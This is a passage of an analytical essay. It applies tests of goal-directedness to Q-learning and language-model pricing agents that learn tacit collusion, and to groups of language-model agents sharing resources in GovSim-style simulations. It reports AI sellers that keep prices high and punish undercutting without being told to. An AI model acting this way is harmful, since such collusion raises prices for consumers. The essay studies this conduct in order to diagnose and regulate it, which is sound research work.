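Later writers agree that the theorem proves much less than its title states. Virgo and colleagues note that it covers only some good regulators, because a regulator can be needlessly complex and still work equally well. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied its input would count as a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) notes that a response that never changes is also a function of the state, and repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as optimal because the temperature hardly varies. Thobani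 (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that this idea of a model covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem gives no evidence that an agent needs an internal model.

The theorem implies little about a group, as the original market shows. If every price from 48 to 52 counts as the same outcome, the agents supply 482, 500 and 518 units for the three levels of demand and let no variety through. Their total supply is a function of demand, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the market is a model of its buyers, although no agent knows what demand is. If the observer records each agent's sales instead of the total, the same market may no longer qualify as a model. A hundred agents can divide 500 units in many ways, and if the division changes from day to day for no reason, the group is unnecessarily complex. A group with no shared model can therefore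 satisfy or fail the theorem depending on how the observer describes it, and the lack of a shared model is no evidence that the group has no goal.

The same paper distinguishes regulators that respond to an error that has already occurred from those that respond to its cause. This distinction is more informative about what members know. When icy air blows past a cow, its brain warms without cooling first, because its skin has sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby argue that regulation by error always leaves some variation in the regulated quantity. So if the price doesn't move even briefly after a surprise change in demand, somebody or something in the population is probably detecting the change before it affects the price, for example by reading the buyers' orders.

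Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. They define a good regulator as one that, if it starts in the right place, can keep the combined state of itself and its environment within an acceptable set indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. For each state of the regulator, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that state. These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer would credit it with one belief that never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue, so the interpretation is informative. The hundred agents fall somewhere in between, because their total supply changes with demand.

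Wentworth gives four conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. It must make the best possible decisions, keep early information until it needs it, and store no more than necessary, and its task must vary widely depending on later information. Suppose the agents in the market see some of the buyers' orders on Monday and learn on Thursday whether to hold the price, the sales or the revenue steady. If the possible tasks are varied enough, and the agents do as well as possible at all of them while storing as little as they can, they must store exactly what Monday's orders imply about the probability of each level of demand. The proof treats the regulator as a single unit, so this information could be spread over a hundred memories with no agent holding all of it. Cutting the agents off from one another on Wednesday would show whether they have to combine what they know.

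### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held the more relaxed view that attributing a goal to something is justified if it helps predict what the thing does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which compares how well a supposed goal predicts a system's decisions with how well random guessing does.

Consider a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time, when the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The observer assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but not that it is good at getting it. For each possible success rate, the observer works out the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing more about the mouse. The best prediction here is that it goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The score for this prediction is the average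 natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random would score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that chose at random would have a goal-directedness of 0. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the cheese's position predicts the behaviour of both equally well.

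The definition allows for several decisions at once, so an observer can apply it to a joint response, most simply by treating the total supply as one decision. Suppose demand is again 480, 500 or 520 units, and the total supply can be 473, 482, 491, 500, 509 or 518. For each level of demand, only one of the six supplies keeps the price between 48 and 52. A population that always chooses that supply scores ln 6 = 1.79, the maximum. The original market does this, so it scores as high as agents who are defending the price.

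If costs rise by 10, the original agents supply 473, 491 and 509 units, and the price is 57, 59 or 61. Their score drops to ln(6/5) = 0.18, because the best prediction is now that they avoid the range. Defenders still score 1.79. If half the record comes from before the rise and half from after it, the original market scores 0.29. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that the measure covers only the conditions in the record. The rise in costs is the kind of intervention that the paper suggests might separate true goals from those that happen to fit.

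Wider bounds lower the score. If any price between 40 and 60 will do, the original market scores 1.19 before the rise in costs, because more of its options would have succeeded. In the paper's own experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target area on a grid while avoiding a cliff, and the score for the best route also fell as the target area grew. When a neural network searched for a goal that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so seemed to be aiming only for that part. An observer who uses the calculation to set the bounds would have the same problem in the market.

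The observer can also treat each agent's offer as a separate decision. The goal of a steady price then predicts the total but not how much each agent sells, because many divisions of the total give the same price. The assumption that each agent sells whatever is profitable at the going price predicts every offer in the original market, before and after costs rise. It therefore predicts the offers better than the group goal does, even though the group goal fits the total perfectly until costs change.

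A goal of maximising the group's profit fits the agents' behaviour much worse. If the hundred agents pursued it together, they would sell only 263 units at a price of about 287, and each would earn about 730 instead of 137.5. The original agents don't do this, so profit-seeking is a goal of each agent, not of the group.

The measure can't always tell a final goal from a means to one. Suppose the agents hold the price at 50 only because buyers leave when it changes, and their supply affects the number of buyers only through the price. A theorem in the same paper shows that the agents will score at least as high for the price as for the number of buyers. For someone who wants to predict the price, it may not matter which one is the final goal until buyers stop caring about the price.

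Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. They train a classifier to estimate how much more likely a way of behaving is if it was chosen to earn rewards in a few particular states than if it was chosen at random. In small simulated environments, behaviour that stayed in the same state tended to score lower. The measure therefore fits homeostasis poorly, because a homeostatic system may be trying to stay in the same state.

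Predictive accounts depend on the observer's choice of variables and goals, as Rajcic and Søgaard complained, but an observer can't make a goal of 50 predict a price of 59 by choosing a different interpretation. Virgo and colleagues regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system.

Predictive fit is less useful for judging whose goal it is. The total supply is the same whether every agent, an operator or a group of watchers aims at 50, so all three populations get the same score for it. Scoring individual decisions helps a little, because the operator's orders to an agent predict that agent's sales at least as well as the price does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that looking inside a system may eventually work better than measuring its behaviour, although the methods for neural networks are still young. When agents send one another messages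 that people can read, an observer can already see part of how they reach a joint decision.

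## Applying the tests to pricing algorithms

Economists have already run experiments that disturb groups much like the hundred sellers, though most of their groups had only two members. Programs that compete on price often settle well above the competitive level, and economists disagree about whether this is collusion. Many use that word only when sellers keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts, so their dispute is close to the question of whether the group defends its price or the price is a by-product.

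### Two programs that learn to set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit and a program that set its price. Both programs chose their prices at the same time in every period. If each seller cared only about the current period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, at which neither could earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

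Both sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table that estimates how much profit each action will bring, now and later, in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns. When a program charges price a in situation s, earns profit π and arrives in situation s′, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′].

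In the main case, the weight of new experience, α, was 0.15, and the weight of a profit one period later, δ, was 0.95. At first the programs always chose prices at random. Over time they did so less often and instead charged the price with the highest entry in the row. They knew nothing about demand, could not communicate, and had no instructions about each other. A run ended when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

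Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The gain was between 70 and 90 per cent over a wide range of learning settings, and in the main case it averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 runs. Both sellers ended at the same constant price in only 28 per cent of runs, and that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97, with 1.78 the most common. In other runs the two sellers charged different prices or their prices moved in cycles. Because the pairs do not all settle at the same price, an observer has to test each pair against its own long-run price.

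### The forced price cut

Once a pair had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. The other program, which followed its learned strategy throughout, cut its price in response. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

This is a state disturbance, and a price can recover from one whether or not it is defended. The path back is more informative. Suppose both sellers are charging 1.78 and the experimenter forces one down to 1.74, which lowers the average price by 0.02. In the next period both sellers charge about 1.55, so the response has increased the deviation to 0.23, more than ten times its original size. A thermostat does not cool a cold room further before heating it. An observer who allowed one period for the response would find positive feedback, while one who allowed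 ten would find that the price had recovered.

Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting is hard to explain if the market is merely a stable system returning to rest, but makes sense as punishment. The overshooting does rule out a system like a marble released on the side of a bowl, which heads straight for the bottom. But a swing is also stable, and when somebody pushes it outwards it moves further out before it comes back, because its speed carries the push forward. The programs' memory of the last prices could carry a price change forward in the same way.

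The effect on profits is better evidence. If one seller stays at 1.78, the other can earn roughly 10 per cent more in that period by cutting its price to about 1.60. But a price war follows, so the forced cut lowered the cutter's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The response therefore removes the reason for undercutting, which a mere return to rest would not need to do.

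In the experiment, the price passes the test for negative feedback, with qualifications, over about seven periods. The experiment gives no evidence of a reference level, because the tables hold estimates of profit and nothing in them compares the current price with 1.78 or any other target.

### Sellers that are language models

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge and typically need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of market for only 300 periods. The instructions were in everyday language and told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next period.

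One version of the instructions repeated the emphasis on profit, while another pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopoly's. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first version, the average price was 1.79 and the sellers earned about 43 per cent of the possible extra profit.

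To test how the agents' plans affected prices, the experimenters restarted runs from early periods and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Agents then charged 0.039 more on average than in the original run. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The experimenters also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, so the opposite effects must come mainly from the sentences.

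Fish and colleagues studied the agents' responses to each other using the ordinary record of prices, without forcing a cut. With the first version of the instructions, when the competitor's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next period. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so a permanent cut by the competitor would eventually lower the agent's price by about 0.02. The response was even weaker with the second version. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is far milder than the 13 per cent cut that a Q-learning program typically made in response to a cut from 1.78. The price record also cannot rule out a common cause that moves both prices. Experimenters who can restart a run at any period could easily force a cut to rule one out.

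### Changing costs, demand and the number of sellers

A parameter disturbance requires a change in the conditions that help to set the price. Several experiments made such a change, but at different points. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

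| Study | Change | Result | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Three or four sellers instead of two | Profit gain of 64 or 56 per cent instead of 85 | Before learning |
| Calvano and colleagues | One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71 per cent | Before learning |
| Calvano and colleagues | Demand varies at random | 80 per cent, or 70 if it varies more | Every period |
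| Calvano and colleagues | One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60 per cent | Every 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average |
| Calvano and colleagues | Each program gets a new rival | A drop to about 20 per cent, then a recovery to somewhat below 85 | After learning |
| Keppo and colleagues | Three, four or five sellers instead of two | Prices 36, 11 or 3 per cent above competitive, instead of 22 | Before the run |

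When the conditions were changed before the sellers adapted, the experiment compares separate populations, each adapted to its own conditions. This is like measuring the body temperature of animals from different climates to find out what happens to one animal that moves. The results show the conditions under which high prices arise. For example, five language-model sellers hardly raise prices, while three raise them more than two do. But the experiment doesn't test whether two sellers that had reached a high price would keep it if a third arrived.

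Random demand changes the conditions within a run, but each change lasts one period and is unrelated to the next. The seller that comes and goes is closer to a parameter disturbance, but the programs had encountered its arrivals while learning, and their tables had separate rows for periods when it was absent. Punishments were mild in this experiment, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Only the new rival was a lasting change that the programs could not have learned about beforehand.

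Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand. If such a change made a firm cut its price, its rival would have to guess whether the firm was cheating or had lower costs. A rise in both sellers' costs would be easier to interpret, but the observer must first decide which variable the pair might be defending. Suppose both have been charging 1.78, with a profit gain of 87 per cent, and both firms' unit cost rises from 1 to 1.25. In this model the competitive price rises to about 1.69 and the monopoly price to 2.00. A pair defending its price would stay at 1.78, and its profit gain would drop to about 46 per cent. A pair defending its profit gain would have to raise its price to about 1.90.

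In the market of 100 agents, a price that followed costs was evidence that the agents were not defending it. Here, a well-run cartel would also raise its price when costs rose. A price that stayed at 1.78 would prove little if the programs had stopped learning, because the situations in their tables do not include costs, and without updates they would charge 1.78 whatever the costs. The experimenter therefore has to let the programs keep learning after costs change.

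### High prices that nobody defends

Some economists think that many of these prices are high because the programs learned badly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) studies Q-learning sellers that eventually stop experimenting, which locks them into whatever prices they have reached. It proves a lower bound on the probability that those prices are above the competitive level. The paper treats collusion as genuine when it rests on reward and punishment, and as spurious when, as in this lock-in, the programs have failed to discover a profitable undercut. It also reports that Abada and Lambin attributed the seemingly collusive results of Q-learning to imperfect exploration.

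Learning at the same time can also mislead sellers. Suppose that both charge 1.60. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, a seller that tried 1.70 alone would lose about 21 per cent of its sales, but if both happened to try 1.70 together, each would lose only about 4 per cent. A seller that ignored its competitor would then conclude that buyers hardly mind a higher price, and would raise its price again. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple programs, which estimate demand and then choose the best price for that estimate, can systematically reach high prices without punishment or threats. Correlation between sellers' experiments is one of the causes it mentions, citing earlier work.

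Calvano and colleagues anticipated this objection. For each pair in the main case, they calculated the best reply to the strategy the other program had learned. In about half the runs, neither program could have done better along the path they were following, and on average the programs missed only 0.2 per cent of the attainable profit. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish, earned little more than competitive profits. When δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Up to 12 points of that could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices.

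These checks make it unlikely that the programs generally fail to find profitable price cuts, but they cover only one family of programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude, and adds that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, more exploration tended to raise the profit gain, up to a point. Differences in how the programs explore may explain part of this conflict. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, argue that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion, and that an earlier contrary result came from programs that explored mechanically. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accepted that such programs sometimes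 reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design. High prices can therefore arise with or without genuine collusion, so an observer has to test each population separately.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, question whether the price wars are punishment. They found that price rises also set off price wars, even though a seller that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival, so the rival has no obvious reason to punish it. They also found programs that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from those. They accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium, but it suggests that the programs defend whatever prices they have become used to, high or low. This counts against the claim that they defend high profits, but not against the claim that a pair defends its own price.

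A forced cut cannot settle whether the price is high because undercutting fails to pay or because no program has discovered that it does. An experimenter would have to let one program search again:

| One program resumes its experiments while the other | If nobody had found a profitable undercut | If retaliation holds the price up |
|---|---|---|
| responds as it had learned to | The price falls | The price stays high |
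| charges 1.78 whatever happens | The price falls | The price falls |

The first row separates the explanations. The second checks that the search can find an undercut worth 10 per cent, since a program that missed even that one would leave the price high in both rows. The 2020 calculations come close to the first row because they replace the search with an exact answer, and they support the retaliation explanation. Nobody can calculate the best reply to the language-model sellers in the same way, because they have no table to read, so someone would have to run the experiment.

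### Do the strategies change when profits fall?

The forced cut tests only what Ashby would have called the fast loop, since both programs follow strategies they have already learned. Q-learning also has a slow loop. Each profit changes an entry in the table, and when another entry in the row becomes the highest, the program's preferred price jumps.

When Calvano and colleagues paired pricing programs with new rivals, the programs showed the kind of recovery that the test for ultrastability is meant to detect. The programs had already settled with their old partners, and their random experiments were switched off. They first tried prices that had worked with the old partner. When those did badly, the slow loop changed their strategies, and they settled again in less than a tenth of the time that the original learning had taken. The profit gain rose from 20 per cent most of the way back to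 its old level.

Each seller's own profit drives the change, and there is no fixed limit that the profit has to cross. A fee would show this. If each program paid a flat fee of 5 per cent of its profit in every period, the most profitable price would stay the same, but the entry for the price in use would gradually fall by 5 per cent, while entries for other prices would keep their old values. Undercutting costs 3 to 4 per cent of discounted profit, so if the table is accurate, the entry for undercutting would soon be the highest in the row. The program would then abandon a price that nothing had disturbed. An experimenter could check this prediction from the updating rule in minutes.

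In the simplified market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms learned a win-stay lose-shift strategy, repeating a price that had just done well and changing it after a bad result. This looks like a simple form of ultrastability. It passes the test only if the observer counts the price, rather than the strategy, as the rule, because only the price changes.

### Is the response matched to the price cut?

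Directive correlation requires that one seller's response fit what the other has done, and that a mismatched response fail. If the focal condition is that prices return to their long-run level, the programs do not pass this test. In 92 per cent of runs, prices returned to that level from all 225 possible pairs of prices, so almost any response would have led back to it. The programs are like the guns that fill the whole sky with shells, which would hit the target wherever it was.

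A different focal condition does better. Suppose it is that a seller does at least as well by keeping its price as by cutting it:

| | The other seller keeps its price | The other seller starts a price war |
|---|---|---|
| One seller keeps its price | **Keeping the price pays** | Keeping the price brings a loss |
| One seller cuts its price | Cutting pays, by about 10 per cent | **Cutting brings a loss, of 3 to 4 per cent** |

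The two matched pairs support the high price and the other two undermine it, so the programs pass if the test only considers whether a cut took place. But their responses don't match the size of the cut, since the other program lowered its price from 1.78 by about 13 per cent however large the cut was. If price rises count as a third case, the price wars that Epivent and Lambin observed after them don't belong among the matched pairs, because a seller that overprices is already losing sales.

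*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes programs that learned to keep prices high with strategies that ignored the rival's actions. Each program punished itself after its own price cuts. With the rival's price as the common cause, these programs would fail the test for directive correlation because their responses don't vary with that price. Their high prices are nevertheless stable for much the same reason as before, since price cuts still lead to punishment. A competition authority that searched only for programs that react to competitors would overlook them.

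### Whose price is it?

The designers chose what each program should maximise and how much the future should count, and these choices strongly affect prices. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two language-model sellers told to take a long view priced 22 per cent above the competitive level, and two short-sighted ones priced at about the competitive level. With one of each, prices were 10 per cent above it. But no designer chose the price of 1.78, which the sellers arrived at while pursuing profit. Fish and colleagues' instructions named no target price, and in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) the agents could not have worked out the competitive and monopoly prices, because these depend on market parameters hidden from them.

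The high price is best attributed to the pair, in a limited sense. Two strategies that learned together hold it in place, but each was trained only to raise its own seller's profit. If either program could keep the price high alone, it would have done so with a new partner, and the profit gain would not have dropped to 20 per cent. The pair also does not behave like one firm that maximises its joint profit. When one seller's costs were lower, joint profit would have been highest if that seller had expanded and the other had contracted, but the less efficient seller took more than its share of the extra profit.

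An outsider who replaced one program with another of the same kind would end the high prices only briefly, since the new pairs returned to them. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices within 2 to 8 per cent of the competitive level over 1,000 periods. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the final price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

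### The verdicts

| Test | Q-learning sellers | Language-model sellers | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Pass within about seven periods, after prices first move the wrong way | Weak evidence, from ordinary price records | A forced cut for language models, and a price held down for good |
| Defence against changed conditions | Undecided | Undecided | A lasting rise in costs or demand after the sellers have settled |
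| Ultrastability | Partial pass for each seller's profit, none shown for the price | Not tested | A flat fee that lowers profit and leaves the best price unchanged |
| Directive correlation | Pass for "undercutting doesn't pay", fail for "the price returns" | Not tested | A replay in which one seller cuts and the other keeps its recorded price |

To choose a remedy, a regulator needs to know why prices are high. Sellers that never found a profitable undercut may only need to search more, while sellers that retaliate would keep prices high however much they searched. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators need only measure whether prices are high, since high prices are what harm consumers. That is reasonable for deciding whether buyers have lost money, but it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of seller. An authority that suspects a market could run the missing experiments. As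 Calvano and colleagues point out, it could demand the pricing programs and run them in a copy of the industry, which it could never do with human managers.

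## Applying the tests to groups of language-model agents

In the pricing experiments, each program pursued its own profit, and nobody gave a pair of programs a shared goal. Researchers have also put groups of language-model agents in situations where all the agents depend on one outcome, and have deliberately disturbed some of these groups. Each agent acts on a prompt, which is a set of written instructions from the experimenter. A group that passes a test may only be carrying out a goal from its members' prompts, so a verdict has to state what goals the prompts contained.

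| Experiment | What the group might hold steady | Goal in each agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | The sum of the agents' guesses | Help the group reach a hidden number |
| Shared lake | The stock of fish | Earn as much as possible in the long run |
| Naming game | The name that everybody uses | Score as many points as possible |

### Hitting a hidden number without talking

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had ten agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guess whole numbers from 0 to 50 that had to add up to a hidden number. The agents could not talk, did not know how many others there were, and heard only "too high" or "too low" after each round. Their prompts advised them to search by halving the remaining range.

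If all ten agents follow this advice in the same way, they get stuck. Suppose the hidden number is 175. Everyone guesses 25, then 12, 18, 15, 16 and 17. A sum of 170 is too low and a sum of 180 is too high, so the group swings between them forever. To reach 175, the agents have to guess different numbers, for example five guessing 17 and five guessing 18.

This is negative feedback with a reference level that the experimenter sets. A program outside the group compares the sum with the hidden number, and the agents move their guesses in the direction that reduces the error. They learn only whether the sum is too high or too low, so their response has no fixed gain. A group whose sum swings between 170 and 180 is also using negative feedback, but its adjustments are too coarse for the sum to settle.

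Riedl repeated the game with four other models and found that the model's ability greatly affected the results. Depending on the prompt, groups based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 5.5 to 14 per cent of games, and most of the groups that failed kept overshooting in both directions. Groups based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent. Agents based on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes failed to answer at all. One typical agent had been told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and it kept repeating the same reasoning because it did not see that the other agents had changed their guesses.

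Groups that reach the target number pass the test for negative feedback, but the goal came from their prompts, as in the market where every agent aims at a price of 50. The game also ends at the first success, so it cannot show whether a group would stay at that number or return to it after a disturbance.

In a test for directive correlation, the hidden number is the common cause, because it determines the correct sum and, through the hints, the agents' guesses. A group that matched every number would pass, since a sum that fits one number is wrong for all the others, but real groups match only some of them. The game does not test for ultrastability, because no variable has limits that, when crossed, would make the agents change their method.

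### A group or a set of individuals

Riedl mainly asked whether the ten agents act as a coordinated group. He ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first had only the rules and the advice about halving. The second gave each agent an invented character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third combined a character with advice to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

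He compared the groups using mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. He calculated how far each guess was from a tenth of the hidden number and sorted these differences into high and low. He sorted the group's total error the same way.

One method measures synergy, the information that two agents' guesses provide only together. Suppose two agents guess high or low at random. In the next round, both will guess high if exactly one of them guessed high in this round, and otherwise both will guess low. An observer who knows only one agent's guess can't predict the next round better than chance, but an observer who knows both guesses can predict it exactly, so the synergy is 1 bit.

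Another measure covers the whole group. It takes the information that the group's present error gives about its next error and subtracts the information that each agent's guess gives on its own:

S = I(error now; next error) − Σ I(agent's guess now; next error).

If ten identical agents swing between too high and too low, the present error gives 1 bit of information about the next one, enough to predict it perfectly, and so does each agent's guess. S is then 1 − 10 = −9. If no single guess predicted anything but the total still did, S would be 1. A positive S means that the group's behaviour is more predictable than its members' guesses can explain. Riedl also measured how much information the guesses of three agents give about the next error, and how much of that the best pair among them gives alone.

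To check whether the scores were due to chance, he recalculated them on scrambled records. In some, he swapped the guesses among the agents within each round, which erases lasting roles. In others, he shuffled blocks of rounds, which breaks the connection between one round and later ones.

With all three prompts, the typical group had more synergy than the scrambled records. Three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error only with the prompt about other agents, and almost all of that information was already in the best pair. Agents with characters took on more distinct roles than agents with the plain prompt, and agents also told to think about the others took on the most distinct roles. Yet GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts. In a further analysis of the first ten rounds, neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success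 on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

Riedl concludes that groups with the last prompt work as an integrated, goal-directed unit. The evidence for integration is fair, though it depends on details of the method. Groups with the last prompt were the only ones without significant synergy when he sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and corrected for a steady trend, but the only ones with it when he compared the groups with simulated agents that search without coordinating. The measures are also weak for judging a single group. On the whole-group measure, about 3.5 per cent of groups passed at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce, although the groups' combined results were highly significant.

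All three groups had the same goal, received the same feedback and did about equally well, so the evidence does not show that any prompt made its group more goal-directed than the others. The measures instead help show how members share the work of reaching a goal. In the market, they might help distinguish a hundred agents that each aim at 50 from a group of watchers and sellers.

### Keeping a lake alive

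Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a resource. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A group survives if the fish last 12 months.

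The stock is an essential variable in Ashby's sense, since the agents lose their income when it runs out. But it could stay at 100 tons even if the agents weren't trying to keep it there. Suppose each agent always catches 8 tons, 40 in all. The remaining 60 tons would double to 120, more than enough to refill the lake every month. If a poacher takes 10 tons, the agents leave 50, and the lake is full again the next month. If the poacher takes 30, the stock falls from 70 to 60 to 40 to nothing. With a fixed catch of 40, the lake recovers from any level above 80 and empties from any level below it.

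*Human Values Matter* (2026) measures this kind of safety margin for the population of a simulated community of language-model agents. It calls the distance between the stable level and the tipping point below it the basin width, which in this lake would be 20 tons. The width indicates how large a disturbance the steady state can withstand, whether or not anyone is acting to maintain it. Anyone trying to maintain it would respond to the loss of 30 tons by catching less. A catch of 35 tons would hold the stock at 70, and a catch of 20 would let the stock recover.

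Most groups never reached a steady state that an observer could disturb. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times each in the fishing version, a version with sheep on a pasture and a version with factories that pollute a river. Groups based on GPT-4o survived most often, in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 per cent, GPT-4-turbo at 40, Qwen-110B at 20 and GPT-4 at 7. Groups based on the other eight models in the main comparison never survived, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

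The three versions have the same underlying arithmetic, but GPT-4o survived in all five fishing runs and in only one of the five pasture runs. Because a group that preserves the fish may not preserve the pasture, a verdict about a group of language-model agents should state how the experimenter described the situation to them.

Talking helped the stronger models, mostly because the agents used the conversations to agree on catch limits, which could serve as reference levels that the group sets for itself. Without conversation, they overused the resource by 22 per cent more. In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues supplied the limit themselves, telling each agent every month how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Groups then lasted about four months longer on average. If these groups had passed a test, some of the credit would belong to the experimenters, who had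 calculated the limit.

### A greedy newcomer and sudden losses

Piatti and colleagues also added a fifth agent to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had been running for three months and had had time to agree on a catch limit. The newcomer was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. This is a parameter disturbance, since the newcomer stays. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, average survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months, and the total catch fell by almost half.

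In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. Changing the source of a disturbance in this way would be a real defence if it happened regularly. But the drop in survival, from eight runs in 15 to five, could easily be due to chance, and Piatti and colleagues describe only one such recovery in detail. The experiment also lacks a comparison in which the four original agents cannot speak to the newcomer, which would show whether it cut back because of their arguments or because the stock was shrinking.

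Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, used sudden losses instead. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents picked apples from six trees. A tree regrows apples only while it has at least one left. A program that always overharvested was present throughout. The experimenters also removed apples one, two or three times per run. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one had a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of being removed.

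Each group's score measured how far apples, trees, equality and the time between meals fell below a common baseline, and how well they recovered. People did best, and their scores hardly changed as the losses got worse. GPT-4 agents that could not communicate did much worse each time the difficulty increased. Those that could communicate held up in several of the middle cases but not in the most severe ones. People apparently left the last apple on a tree, while the GPT-4 agents tended to take it.

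Removing apples is a state disturbance, and trees with apples left on them recover by themselves, so the score combines the agents' response with the trees' regrowth. The overharvesting program was there from the start, so the groups never had to adjust to its arrival. The most direct sign of a defence is that apples were shared slightly less equally when agents could communicate. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this is because the agents kept the program away from the trees.

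### A lake that shrinks for good

Piatti and colleagues listed a sudden loss of fish and a change in their reproduction rate as future experiments. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, came close to the second by reducing the lake's capacity. In his version of GovSim, which lasts 12 rounds, five agents each need 7 units of fish per round, or 35 in total. An agent that cannot cover this from its catch or its savings drops out permanently. The lake's capacity stays at 100, falls to 65, or falls to 56. A full lake can then sustain a catch of 50, 32.5 or 28 units per round, respectively, and 28 is exactly enough for four agents.

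In half the runs, the agents could also make laws. They wrote each law as a short computer program, software tested it, and the agents voted on it. A law could limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or expel a member, and it stayed in force for later rounds. This gave the groups something like Ashby's slow loop. Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition and counted the runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

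| Capacity of the lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank, almost every group failed, partly because the disturbances were very large. With a capacity of 65, a group could survive only by saving almost perfectly in the early rounds, and with a capacity of 56, fishing could not feed five agents. To protect the lake, a group had to lose a member or find food elsewhere.

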